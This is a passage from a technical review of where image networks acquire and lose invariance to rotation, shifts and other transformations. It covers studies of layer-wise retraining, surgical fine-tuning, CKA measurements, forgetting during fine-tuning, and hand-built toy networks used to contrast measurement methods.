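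The 2019 and 2023 measurements of normalized variance are more direct evidence about fully trained networks. In those measurements, too, augmentation mostly affected the last layers of simple networks. The retraining experiment is consistent with this, but it could have given the same result even if full training had produced the invariance in other layers.

### Invariance near the input or the output

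In the same paper, Quiroga and colleagues compared augmentation with two specialised designs, which they chose because one puts invariance near the input and the other near the output.

A spatial transformer network first rotates the image to a standard orientation. A small side network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer estimates the rotation angle.

A group-equivariant network instead applies each filter at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, much like the four edge detectors described earlier. Later layers combine the activations for all four orientations, and the network takes the maximum over them shortly before classification. Using four orientations quadruples the number of channels, so Quiroga and colleagues halved the number of weights as a compromise.

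After training on rotated images, neither design was noticeably more accurate than an ordinary network trained with the same augmentation. Designers can therefore build in the invariance at either end of the network and get about the same accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to add it at the end. However, the group-equivariant networks may have been at a disadvantage because their design covers only quarter turns, while the test images could be rotated by any angle.

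When the models were trained on upright images instead, the spatial transformer had no advantage on rotated images, as expected, because its side network never had to rotate images during training. The AllConvolutional version of the group-equivariant network was about 10 percentage points more accurate on rotated images than the other models, but the simple version was not. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the AllConvolutional design puts more pressure on the convolutional layers to learn good features.

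The difference in how the two versions end may be a better explanation. Taking the maximum over orientations doesn't change where each activation is, so a quarter turn of the image still moves it. The AllConvolutional network removes the effect of this shift by averaging over positions, but the simple network's fully connected layer remains sensitive to it.

### When retraining early layers works best

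For some changes to an image, retraining early layers works better than retraining late ones. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large dataset, then retrained one block of layers at a time on a small dataset that differed from it. They call this surgical fine-tuning.

In one experiment, a ResNet with 26 layers was trained on CIFAR-10 and then retrained on 1,000 images with a corruption, such as noise or blur. A second experiment, Entity-30, kept the same classes but changed what they contained, for example by using different kinds of vegetables. A third, CIFAR-Flip, kept the same images but reversed the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the changed data, averaged over three runs. The best block is the one that did best on separate validation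 images.

| Change | Which block worked best | No retraining | Whole network retrained | Best block retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Different members of each class (Entity-30) | Middle | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Reversed labels (CIFAR-Flip) | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |

Lee and colleagues explain this by what changed in the task. Corruption alters the pixels but not the image's larger structure, so adjusting the first layers is enough. Reversing the labels leaves all the features as useful as before, so the last layer only has to assign them to different classes.

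Transformers showed a similar contrast on real data. For tissue images from different hospitals, where the lighting varied, retraining only the first layer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for retraining the whole network. For satellite images of different regions, retraining the last three layers reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network.

These results also show that the number of weights does not determine which layers are best to retrain. The first block of a ResNet usually has the fewest weights, because later blocks have more channels, yet retraining it worked best for corrupted images.

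#### Undoing one change or ignoring many

Lee and colleagues also prove, for a network with two fully connected layers, that retraining the first layer can always compensate for certain corruptions. The network computes

f(x) = v · ReLU(Bx),

where B contains the weights of the first layer and v those of the last. Suppose the corruption turns every image x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ gives BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, so the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. If the corruption halves the brightness, for example, doubling the weights in B restores the original activations. Retraining only v may not be enough, because the frozen first layer may ignore something that now matters. If B reads only the first of two pixels and the corruption swaps them, no choice of v can recover the pixel that the network needs.

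However, a network can compensate for a corruption without becoming invariant to it. Lee and colleagues retrained on one corruption at a time and tested the network only on images with that corruption. Doubling the weights restores darkened images to normal brightness for the later layers, but it also makes normal images twice as bright. Quiroga and colleagues required more than compensation, because their retrained networks had to classify digits at all angles, and no single correction works for every angle. For some corruptions, the difference between compensation and invariance may be small. For instance, a first layer that averages out noise may change clean images very little.

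The proof also doesn't carry over to rotations or mirror images in a convolutional network, because a convolution can't move activations to distant positions. Applying the filter (−1, 1) to the row (0, 5, 5, 5) gives (5, 0, 0). The mirrored row is (5, 5, 5, 0), and a retrained filter would have to turn it into (5, 0, 0) to give the later layers the same input as before. No two-pixel filter can do this, because the first two positions both cover the pixels 5 and 5 and so have equal outputs. A fully connected first layer could do it just by rearranging its weights.

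The two studies are therefore consistent. Early convolutional layers are well suited to correcting a fixed change to local pixel patterns, but classifying digits at every angle requires combining information from different positions and orientations, which later layers can do more easily.

#### Damage at a known location

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block of the 26-layer ResNet, so they knew which block was damaged. They then retrained one block at a time on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

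| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole network | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the noise was in one of the three blocks, retraining that block worked best, so retraining can sometimes locate a fault. But when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well as retraining the last layer, so the layer whose retraining restores accuracy is not necessarily the one that caused the loss.

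When the first block was damaged (first column), retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%, so later layers can't always make up for poor input. Their success with rotated digits therefore suggests that the frozen layers in the rotation experiment had kept useful information.

#### Few images and many weights

The amount of data affects which layers are best to retrain. With few images, retraining the whole network can damage good features. Lee and colleagues prove that in a two-layer linear network, retraining everything can leave an error that retraining only the first layer would remove, because the last layer adjusts to the few new examples and no longer suits inputs they don't include. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of retraining only the first block over retraining the whole network shrank as the number of training images grew. Quiroga and colleagues had the full MNIST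 training set, so this problem affects their results less.

Experiments without labels show the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues adapted networks to corrupted test images by making their averaged predictions for each image more confident. When they restored the original weights after each image, adapting the whole network gave 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adapting only the first layer gave 69.0%. When they let the changes accumulate across images, the whole network reached 69.7% and the first layer 75.4%. On corrupted ImageNet images, accumulated changes to the whole network reduced its accuracy to 1.8%. Part of the advantage of adapting early layers therefore comes from limiting how much the network can change.

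Testing every block separately takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried estimating which layers need to change from

relative gradient norm = size of the gradient / size of the weights,

where the gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. They gave layers with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. In the experiment with noisy weights, the damaged layers received the highest rates. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method reached 81.4% in a single run, between the 79.9% of ordinary retraining and the 82.8% of the best block.

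### Which layers augmentation changes during fine-tuning

Another way to choose layers for retraining is to train all of them and see which ones augmentation affects. In *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, Iceland and Kanan (2023) trained each of four ResNets twice without augmentation and once with each of ten augmentations or combinations of them. They trained ResNet-32 and ResNet-56 from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

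Iceland and Kanan compared corresponding layers of these networks by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two layers have the same pattern of similarities between images. If n₁ and n₂ are the two networks without augmentation and a is a network with it, the impact of the augmentation on a layer is

impact = (CKA(n₁, n₂) − ½[CKA(n₁, a) + CKA(n₂, a)]) / CKA(n₁, n₂).

If the two networks without augmentation have a CKA of 0.90 with each other, and their CKAs with the augmented network are 0.80 and 0.82, which average 0.81, the impact is (0.90 − 0.81)/0.90, or 10%. Dividing by the first CKA matters because two networks differ somewhat even if they train the same way.

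In the fine-tuned networks, later layers generally changed more than early ones, especially with random crops, AutoAugment (which combines transformations such as rotations and shears) and methods that mix two images. The CIFAR-10 networks showed no consistent pattern, and some augmentations considerably affected the layers in their first half. The table shows the impact averaged over all layers.

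| Augmentation | ResNet-32, from scratch | ResNet-56, from scratch | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | −0.12% | 1.25% | 0.26% | −0.12% |
| Random crops | 2.93% | 3.89% | 3.89% | 3.46% |
| AutoAugment | 1.17% | 8.13% | 4.32% | 3.39% |
| Mixup | 7.26% | 3.28% | 16.91% | −0.14% |
| CutMix | 4.92% | 15.63% | 2.11% | 5.75% |

Iceland and Kanan suggest that the early layers of the fine-tuned networks changed little because they already had good general features from ImageNet, while the later layers still had to learn features for the new classes. The early layers may also have stayed similar under any augmentation simply because all the fine-tuned networks of one design began with the same weights and trained with a learning rate a hundred times lower than that of the CIFAR-10 networks. The two groups of networks also differed in dataset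 and size, so the comparison can't show that fine-tuning itself caused the difference.

The largest impacts are weak evidence about the transformations discussed here, because they come from mixup, which blends two images and their labels rather than leaving an image's class unchanged. The ResNet-18 trained with mixup was also only 49.75% accurate, compared with 70% to 73% for the other ResNet-18s, so its high impact may partly reflect poor training. Some impacts were negative, meaning that the augmented network was more similar to the two networks trained without augmentation than those two were to each other. Each design had only one such unaugmented pair, so an impact of 1% or 2% is hard to distinguish from chance.

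More fundamentally, CKA as Iceland and Kanan use it does not measure invariance, because they compare different networks on the same validation images. Schlesinger and colleagues instead used it to compare a layer's activations before and after a transformation. Suppose a layer in one network outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three upright images and the same values when the images are rotated. The corresponding layer in another network also outputs 1, 2 and 3 for the upright images, but 3, 1 and 2 for the rotated ones. The CKA between the two layers on the upright images is 1, although only the first layer is invariant to the rotation.

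Horizontal flips had almost no average impact on the fine-tuned networks, yet gave some of the highest accuracies. The networks may have become more invariant to flips without changing how they represent ordinary images, or they may already have been invariant, since training on ImageNet often includes flips. Measuring each layer's response to flipped images would distinguish between these explanations.

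Iceland and Kanan propose a test to connect their measurements with retraining. They would train pairs of networks with augmentation, freeze certain layers in only one network of each pair, and compare the accuracies. If freezing a layer lowered accuracy, that would show the layer needs to change for the network to benefit fully from augmentation. The size of the change in CKA is not enough to show this, because a layer may change a lot without affecting accuracy.

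## How further training can remove invariance

Retraining some layers on transformed images can make a network more invariant to the transformation, but further training on images without that transformation can make it less invariant.

The clearest evidence concerns shifts and depends on a distinction between two abilities. A network trained on cats in every part of the image can usually recognise a new cat in any of those places, which Biscione and Bowers call trained invariance. Online invariance is the ability to learn a new object in one place and then recognise it in places where it never appeared during training. People can often do this after seeing an unfamiliar object once. Tests of augmentation usually measure only trained invariance, because the test images belong to classes that already appeared in transformed form during training.

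### Learning an object in one place

To test online invariance, Biscione and Bowers shrank images to 50 by 50 pixels and placed them on a black canvas of 224 by 224. They fine-tuned all layers of each network with every object at the middle of the left edge, then tested it on the same images at positions across the canvas. Only the position differed between training and testing, so the errors do not reflect difficulty with new examples of a class. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained position.

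With 26 handwritten letters, a VGG16 network that started from random weights was about 5% accurate across the canvas, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. A VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet reached 84%. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the pretrained network had learned to handle shifts because random crops moved objects around within the image.

They also compared seven networks on five datasets of ten classes each. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy at new positions in every case. When trained from random weights, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing, while DenseNet-121, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, did well on most datasets. Extra padding and blurring before subsampling helped slightly, but much less than pretraining.

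Global average pooling gave mixed results. It raised the accuracy of a VGG16 without pretraining to 98%, but ResNet-50, which includes this pooling by design, did poorly without pretraining. ResNet-50's accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests that recognition depended on how the object lined up with the subsampling grid. But VGG16 also subsamples, and Biscione and Bowers could not explain why the two networks differed.

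### How much shifting the network needs to see

Biscione and Bowers next replaced ImageNet with much simpler images. They pretrained networks on small objects placed at random across the canvas, then fine-tuned them on objects in one place. The networks could often then recognise those objects elsewhere on the canvas. For example, a VGG16 pretrained on shifted letters and fine-tuned on digits in one place recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

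Networks usually did well when the pretraining images were more complex than the fine-tuning images, but not when they were simpler. Pretraining on shifted MNIST digits worked for a set of just ten object images and partly for Japanese characters, but not for clothing or for ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. Pretraining on the ten object images worked poorly for every other dataset.

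Further experiments with VGG16 limited where each letter could appear during training.

| Letters and their positions in training | Recognition at other positions |
|---|---|
| 18 letters, two in each of nine areas | Letters recognised only in their own area |
| All letters, everywhere except the upper-right quarter | Partial, though perfect for E and Z |
| A to S outside the upper-right quarter, T to Z inside it | A to S recognised only where they had appeared |
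| 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters everywhere, the rest only in the upper-right quarter | The remaining letters never recognised elsewhere |

Biscione and Bowers conclude that a network must be trained on every class in every position to become invariant to shifts. In every experiment except the second, however, position helped predict the class. If Z appears only in the upper right, an object in the lower left is never a Z, so training rewards the network for ruling out Z there. A network could therefore represent shapes independently of position and still use position to choose the letter.

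Testing new objects helps to distinguish these possibilities. After the experiment with nine areas, Biscione and Bowers fine-tuned the network on digits in one place, and it failed to recognise them elsewhere, so the training in the nine-area experiment had not produced usable online invariance. They report no such test for the experiment in the last row.

### New objects and other transformations

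In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) extended the work to rotation, size, brightness, contrast and viewpoint. They avoided fine-tuning because it might erase the invariance they wanted to measure. Instead, they compared a target object with five candidates, one of which was the same object under a different random transformation, and counted how often that candidate's last-layer activations were the most similar to the target's.

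The objects came from classes the networks had never trained on. Networks trained on transformed objects chose correctly about 90% of the time, or about 70% for changes of viewpoint, compared with 20% for guessing. Fifty training objects were enough. Training on one transformation did not help with the others, except that training on either brightness or contrast helped with the other.

This seems to conflict with the low invariance that Hernández-García and König found in 2019 in a network trained with augmentation. Biscione and Bowers attribute the conflict to the use of Euclidean distance, which is also affected by changes in the overall size of the activations. Their own scores fell when they used this measure, but the networks trained on transformed objects still scored clearly higher than the others.

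Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested how far invariance carries over to unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18s on objects pasted onto landscapes, each with a different one of 18 transformations. They measured invariance by dividing the distance between a network's activations for two transformed versions of an image by the average distance between its activations for any two images, so 0 means perfect invariance.

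| Test images | Trained with the tested transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects of the same kind. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two kinds of network differed by only 0.07, and the scores varied widely between transformations.

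*MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for comparing networks with human vision, provides images for testing online invariance to shifts, rotation, rescaling, shear and viewpoint.

### Similarity before and after fine-tuning

Biscione and Bowers measured invariance at several stages of the shift experiment to find out why some networks failed after fine-tuning. They applied their cosine-based metric to the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. A value of 1 means perfect invariance, and 0 means none.

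| Stage | Objects tested | Invariance metric |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | All datasets | Below 0.2 in almost all cases |
| After training on shifted objects | Same dataset | Near 1 |
| After training on shifted objects | New datasets | 0.83 on average |
| After fine-tuning in one place | Fine-tuning dataset | Lower on average |

The metric fell most clearly when networks were pretrained on a simple dataset and then fine-tuned on a more complex one, the same combination that gave low accuracy. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) had already reported this pattern in VGG16 using plain cosine similarity. Fine-tuning on more complex images reduced the similarity to the level of an untrained network.

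Even fine-tuning on the same objects could reduce invariance to position. Networks first learned to classify ShapeNet objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same dataset with every object in one place, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%.

### Was the invariance overwritten?

Biscione and Bowers write that the fall in the metric "can be only explained by catastrophic interference", also called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that an old ability depends on. More complex images require larger changes to the weights, which would explain why training on them lowered the metric more.

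The ShapeNet result rules out the possibility that the networks never learned the trained invariance, because they could recognise the objects everywhere before fine-tuning. For new datasets, the average score of 0.83 is good evidence that the networks had also acquired much of the online invariance.

But the difference between 0.83 and 1 could matter. If a new output layer learns to recognise an object partly from an activation that changes when the object moves, the network could fail at other positions even if fine-tuning left the earlier layers unchanged. Biscione and Bowers could have tested this by freezing everything except the output layer and training that layer on objects at one position. High accuracy across the canvas would have shown that the earlier layers were invariant enough, and that changing them caused the failures.

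The networks may also have learned to ignore places where no objects appeared during fine-tuning. Biscione and Bowers suggest this for ShapeNet and treat it as compatible with interference. It can't be the full explanation, because a network that ignored those places entirely would be right only about 10% of the time there, and average accuracy was nearly 80%.

The metric doesn't distinguish between ignoring a position and representing it differently. Suppose a layer outputs (1, 0, 0, 0) for a car on the left and (0, 1, 0, 0) for a chair on the left. If it ignores the right side, it might output (0, 0, 1, 0) for either object there. If it represents the right side separately, it might output (0, 0, 1, 0) for the car and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the chair. The metric is 0 in both cases, although the two objects have different outputs on the right only in the second. Comparing the outputs for different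 objects at the same unused position would reveal the difference.

Fine-tuning can also remove invariance without changing the weights for positions where no objects appear. Suppose a fully connected unit adds an activation from the left of the image to one from the right, each with a weight of 1. An object that produces an activation of 4 then gives an output of 4 on either side. During fine-tuning with objects only on the left, the activation on the right is always 0, so its weight receives no gradient and stays at 1. If the left weight rises to 2, the unit outputs 8 for the object on the left but still 4 for the same object on the right.

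### Which layers lost the invariance

The study does not show where in the networks the loss of invariance occurred. Biscione and Bowers froze no layers during fine-tuning and reported the metric only for the penultimate layer, even in their appendices. In VGG16, the activations they measured depend on 13 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and a change in any of these layers could have lowered the metric.

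Further training could plausibly remove invariance by changing the fully connected layers, because they have separate weights for each position. The VGG-16 classifiers of Alabau-Bosque and colleagues support this, since they had the same convolutional layers but differed in their sensitivity to shifts. However, the researchers did not fine-tune an invariant classifier, so they did not test whether fine-tuning removes invariance.

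Position-specific weights are also unlikely to explain all the losses. Biscione and Bowers found the same effect of dataset order in all four networks they pretrained on shifted objects, including ResNet-50, which has no such weights because it computes its class scores from channel averages. Those averages must have depended on position, which suggests the loss arose in the convolutional layers.

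#### Experiments on forgotten classes

Researchers have tested individual layers more directly when studying how networks forget classes. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. During the second stage, the early layers changed little and the later layers changed a lot, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA).

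They then reset some layers to the weights they had before the second stage. Resetting the last layers restored much more accuracy on the first five classes than resetting the same number of early layers. This is stronger evidence than the change in CKA, because undoing the changes to the last layers brought the old ability back. They also froze the early layers during the second stage, which had little effect on accuracy for the new classes. The early layers therefore did not need to change for the network to learn those classes, but they may still play a part in forgetting.

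*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) disputes the general claim that later layers cause forgetting. In some of its experiments, the early layers caused the forgetting and the later ones were unaffected. The paper suggests that network size may explain the disagreement, because the VGG network in the 2020 experiments had only a quarter of the usual number of channels.

The same reset could help find which layers lost invariance. After fine-tuning a network with objects in one place, one would restore a few layers at a time to their earlier weights and measure accuracy across the canvas. A large recovery would suggest that changes to those layers contributed to the loss, but a failure to recover would be hard to interpret because a restored layer might not work well with its fine-tuned neighbours.

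A more recent method is to freeze one group of weights at a time during the new training and measure how much forgetting this prevents. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) applies it to language models. Freezing a group of output-layer weights that received very small gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without impairing learning of the new material. Freezing comparable weights in the input layer made almost no difference. The experiments also included controls that froze equal numbers of weights elsewhere. Such controls matter for convolutional networks too, because their layers differ greatly in size.

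Fine-tuning studies from 2025 and 2026 also measure parts of this process, but not the loss of invariance in each layer of a convolutional network. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) uses CKA and linear probes to compare each block of a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on telescope images. Its developers used the results to decide which early blocks to freeze. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) measures invariance in two face recognition models after fine-tuning. The invariance score for an attribute such as head angle or lighting changed most when the model was fine-tuned on that attribute, but the score is for the model's output, not for each layer.

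### Keeping invariance during further training

Such losses are not limited to small objects on black canvases. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that a pretrained vision transformer was 53.2% accurate on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. Fine-tuning it on one set of photographs reduced this to 51.2%, and fine-tuning it on another reduced it to 44.1%. These figures measure robustness at the output, and the drop may or may not come from reduced invariance in the inner layers.

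The simplest precaution is to include the transformation in the new training images. In Biscione and Bowers's experiments, every object was in the same place during fine-tuning, so the loss did not penalize the networks for becoming less invariant. Speicher and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on transformed images. With 200 images, networks pretrained on the same transformations were still clearly more accurate than networks pretrained on other ones. With 2,000 images, this advantage shrank, because the other networks could learn the missing invariance during fine-tuning. The experiment measured accuracy, so it did not show directly how invariance changed.

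Another approach is to penalise changes to the network's activations. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer on five medical datasets in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the last layer's CKA with the pretrained network averaged 0.52. Adding the penalty raised this to 0.68 and lowered the average performance score only from 72.0 to 71.0. Much of the change was therefore unnecessary for the new task. It is unclear whether the penalty also preserves invariance, because CKA between two networks on ordinary images does not measure invariance.

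Such a penalty can also prevent a network from learning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between cities. The training examples used cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was 89%, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. With a penalty on changes to the activations, only models whose pretrained activations already suited the task learned it well. Large changes during ordinary fine-tuning may therefore compensate for unsuitable features.

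Freezing the whole pretrained network prevents further training from overwriting it. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) adds a small network with one hidden layer to the end of a frozen one and trains only the addition to be invariant. The loss still matters, because training the addition with SimCLR's loss could badly distort the original features as they pass through it.

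## Whether invariance has a location in the network

Three tiny networks, built by hand so that everything about them is known, give the same answers for every rotated image but become invariant in different layers. They show what each kind of measurement would find.

### Three networks with the same output

Each image has 2 by 2 pixels, listed clockwise from the top left, and the list wraps around. In class A, a dim pixel (1) comes just after a bright one (2), as in (2, 1, 0, 0). In class B, the dim pixel comes just before the bright one, so the upright image is (2, 0, 0, 1). A clockwise quarter turn moves every value one place along. Two classes at four angles make eight images, all with the same total brightness. All three networks output (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B at every angle.

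The aligning network turns each image until the bright pixel is at the top left. Its first layer then passes on the second and fourth pixels, which are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and the classifier copies them.

The orientation network has a filter that computes ReLU(2p₁ + p₂ − 4), where p₁ and p₂ are the first two pixels. The result is 1 for the upright A and 0 for the other seven images. Three rotated copies of this filter detect A at the other angles, and four more filters detect B. A combining layer takes the maximum over the four orientations for each class, and the classifier copies the two results.

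The memorising network passes all four pixels unchanged to its classifier. The classifier stores the eight images with their classes and outputs the class of the image that matches the input.

The table gives each network's results. For the retraining row, we start from versions that work only on upright images: the aligning network doesn't rotate images, the orientation network reads only its upright filters, and the memorising network has stored only two images. For the last row, we train only the classifier, using one upright image of a new class, (2, 0, 1, 0).

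| Measurement | Aligning network | Orientation network | Memorising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized variance, first layer | 0 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Normalized variance, just before the classifier | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Angle read by a linear probe, first layer | 25% (guessing) | 100% | 100% |
| Angle read by a linear probe, just before the classifier | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Part whose retraining adds the invariance | Aligning step | Combining layer | Classifier |
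| New class learned from one upright image | Recognised at all angles | Recognised at all angles | Recognised only upright |

Retraining the classifier can't restore the aligning network's accuracy after the turn is removed. An upright A and an upside-down B then both reach the classifier as (1, 0), and every other A image likewise gives the classifier the same input as a B image.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* proves that a network's outputs determine a property of its inner layers only if every permitted network with the same outputs has that property. Invariance before the classifier does not meet this condition, because the memorising network gives the same outputs without it.

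### Which network the published results resemble

Few results from ordinary networks point to alignment. Early layers had low normalized variance on CIFAR-10 in 2019, which resembles alignment, but a small convolutional filter can't rotate a whole image, and differences in brightness between photographs can produce low scores without any alignment. Designers usually have to add an alignment step, as in a spatial transformer. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023) presents a learned alignment method, compares it to mental rotation and proposes using it to transfer invariance between classes.

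The orientation network better matches the rotated copies of features in InceptionV1 and the networks in which Lin and colleagues saw equivariance fall and invariance rise with depth. But even the deepest layers of the networks they tested were far from perfectly invariant, even though the test used only rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% and scale changes of up to 10%.

In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) examined a network designed to be equivariant to quarter turns. Amin measured how quickly the activations spread into new dimensions as images were added, either one group at a time or at random. In the layers designed to be invariant, grouping the images by angle made no difference beyond the variation between training runs, but grouping them by digit did. The layer after the combining step in the orientation network would show the same pattern.

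Other results fit the memorising network better. In the All-CNN of Hernández-García and colleagues, no layer was more invariant than the pixels, and Yan and Huang could still read zoom from the last block of a ResNet-18. Invariance that differs from class to class, as in the 2019 class-by-class scores, also fits a classifier that learns each class separately. The success of retraining late layers fits both the orientation network and the memorising network, so it doesn't favour either. Real networks may well combine the two, with some shared features for different orientations and some cases learned separately.

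### Three meanings of "in layer k"

The claim that invariance is in layer k can mean that it first appears there, that the output's invariance depends on that layer, or that retraining could add it there, and each of these needs its own experiment.

Rotating the input and checking which layers' activations change shows where invariance first appears. In the orientation network, rotation changes the filter activations but not the combined ones, so invariance first appears in the combining layer. Trained networks rarely have such a sharp boundary, so the location usually depends on the measure and on how low a layer must score to count as invariant.

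To find out whether the output's invariance depends on a layer, we have to disable or replace part of that layer. If we delete the two filters for 90° from the orientation network, it no longer recognises either class at that angle. The invariance therefore depends on these filters, although it first appears one layer later.

A common method for such tests is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), most such studies test whether restoring or transplanting a component brings back some behaviour. For rotation, one could copy activations from the upright image's run into the run for its rotated copy. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, copying any whole layer would be uninformative, because everything after it would then match the upright run. The experiment has to copy something smaller, such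 as a single channel.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) goes further and changes a single direction in the activations of a vision transformer. A linear probe reads the distance of objects along this direction. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention computes

h' = h − (h · w)w.

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The experiment repeats the removal with ten random directions to check whether removing any direction would do as much damage. The same test could show whether a classifier uses the rotation information a probe finds. If removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy on rotated images much more than removing random directions did, the later layers probably relied on that direction, although it might also carry information about the class.

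Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a layer could acquire invariance by retraining it on rotated images and freezing the rest of the network. A fully trained network may owe its invariance to a different layer. For example, a memorising network that has stored only the two upright images becomes invariant if we train an aligning step in front of it, while the full version gets its invariance from its classifier.

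Research on language models suggests that the difference matters in practice. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used a form of activation patching to locate facts in a model, then edited the facts in different layers. The choice of layer predicted some of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. This is a reason to be wary of choosing which layers to retrain based on where a behaviour seems to be, although facts in language models differ from invariances in image networks.

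### Whether there is a general mechanism to locate

All these experiments assume that the network has some mechanism for handling rotation. The last row of the table suggests checking this by testing the network on rotated images of a class that it has rarely seen rotated. It should handle them if it has a general mechanism, but not if it has memorised individual cases.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images to leave 7,864 training examples, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes so that the results would not depend on particular characters. In separate experiments, they rotated the characters by any angle, brightened the background, or thickened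 or thinned the strokes. They transformed each training image only once, so a class with five examples had only five rotations in the training data.

Their measure compares the class probabilities P for an image with the probabilities Q for a transformed copy:

D(P, Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Qⱼ).

The KL divergence between a network's output probabilities before and after an image is transformed is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, and 0.23 if they change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). Zhou and colleagues averaged it over the test images of each class.

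For all three transformations, both a ResNet and a simple convolutional network were less invariant on classes with fewer training images. Showing rare classes more often near the end of training helped, but a large gap remained, because repeating an image doesn't provide new rotations of it.

Small classes also had fewer different characters to learn from, which could have explained the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore built datasets in which every class had five original images, and larger classes differed only in having a greater number of transformed versions of those five. The trend was the same, so the variety of transformations accounts for much of it.

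They then trained a generative model to produce the transformations without class labels, and used it to augment the rare classes. With resampling, this raised accuracy averaged over classes from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. Accuracy also rose from 64.5% to 75.2% on a dataset of German traffic signs, but did not improve on iNaturalist, a much larger set of species photographs. So at least for brightness and stroke thickness, the common classes contained enough information to learn a transformation that also worked on rare ones, but ordinary training didn't make full use of it. They did not try the generative model on rotation.

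#### How much the probabilities can show

The measure depends on the network's confidence as well as its invariance. Suppose a transformation lowers the correct class's score by 1 while the only other score stays at 0. D is about 0.005 if the correct score falls from 5 to 4, but 0.12, about 26 times as much, if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5. A network is likely to be less confident about classes with five examples, so part of the trend could arise even if the inner layers were equally stable for all classes.

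This may help explain why Biscione and Bowers found the opposite in 2021. Their matching task needs no classifier for the new class and requires only that a new object be more similar to its transformed copy than to four other objects. Their training data also included many transformed examples of every class. Inner layers could therefore have considerable general invariance that a classifier trained on five upright or barely varied examples fails to use. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the inner layers, so this explanation is untested on their networks.

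#### Why transfer might fail

Zhou and colleagues ended by asking why classifiers struggle to transfer invariance. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) comes closest to an answer. Perin and Deny trained networks on MNIST digits at eight angles but left out the upright images of one digit. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, but adding more angles to the training data did.

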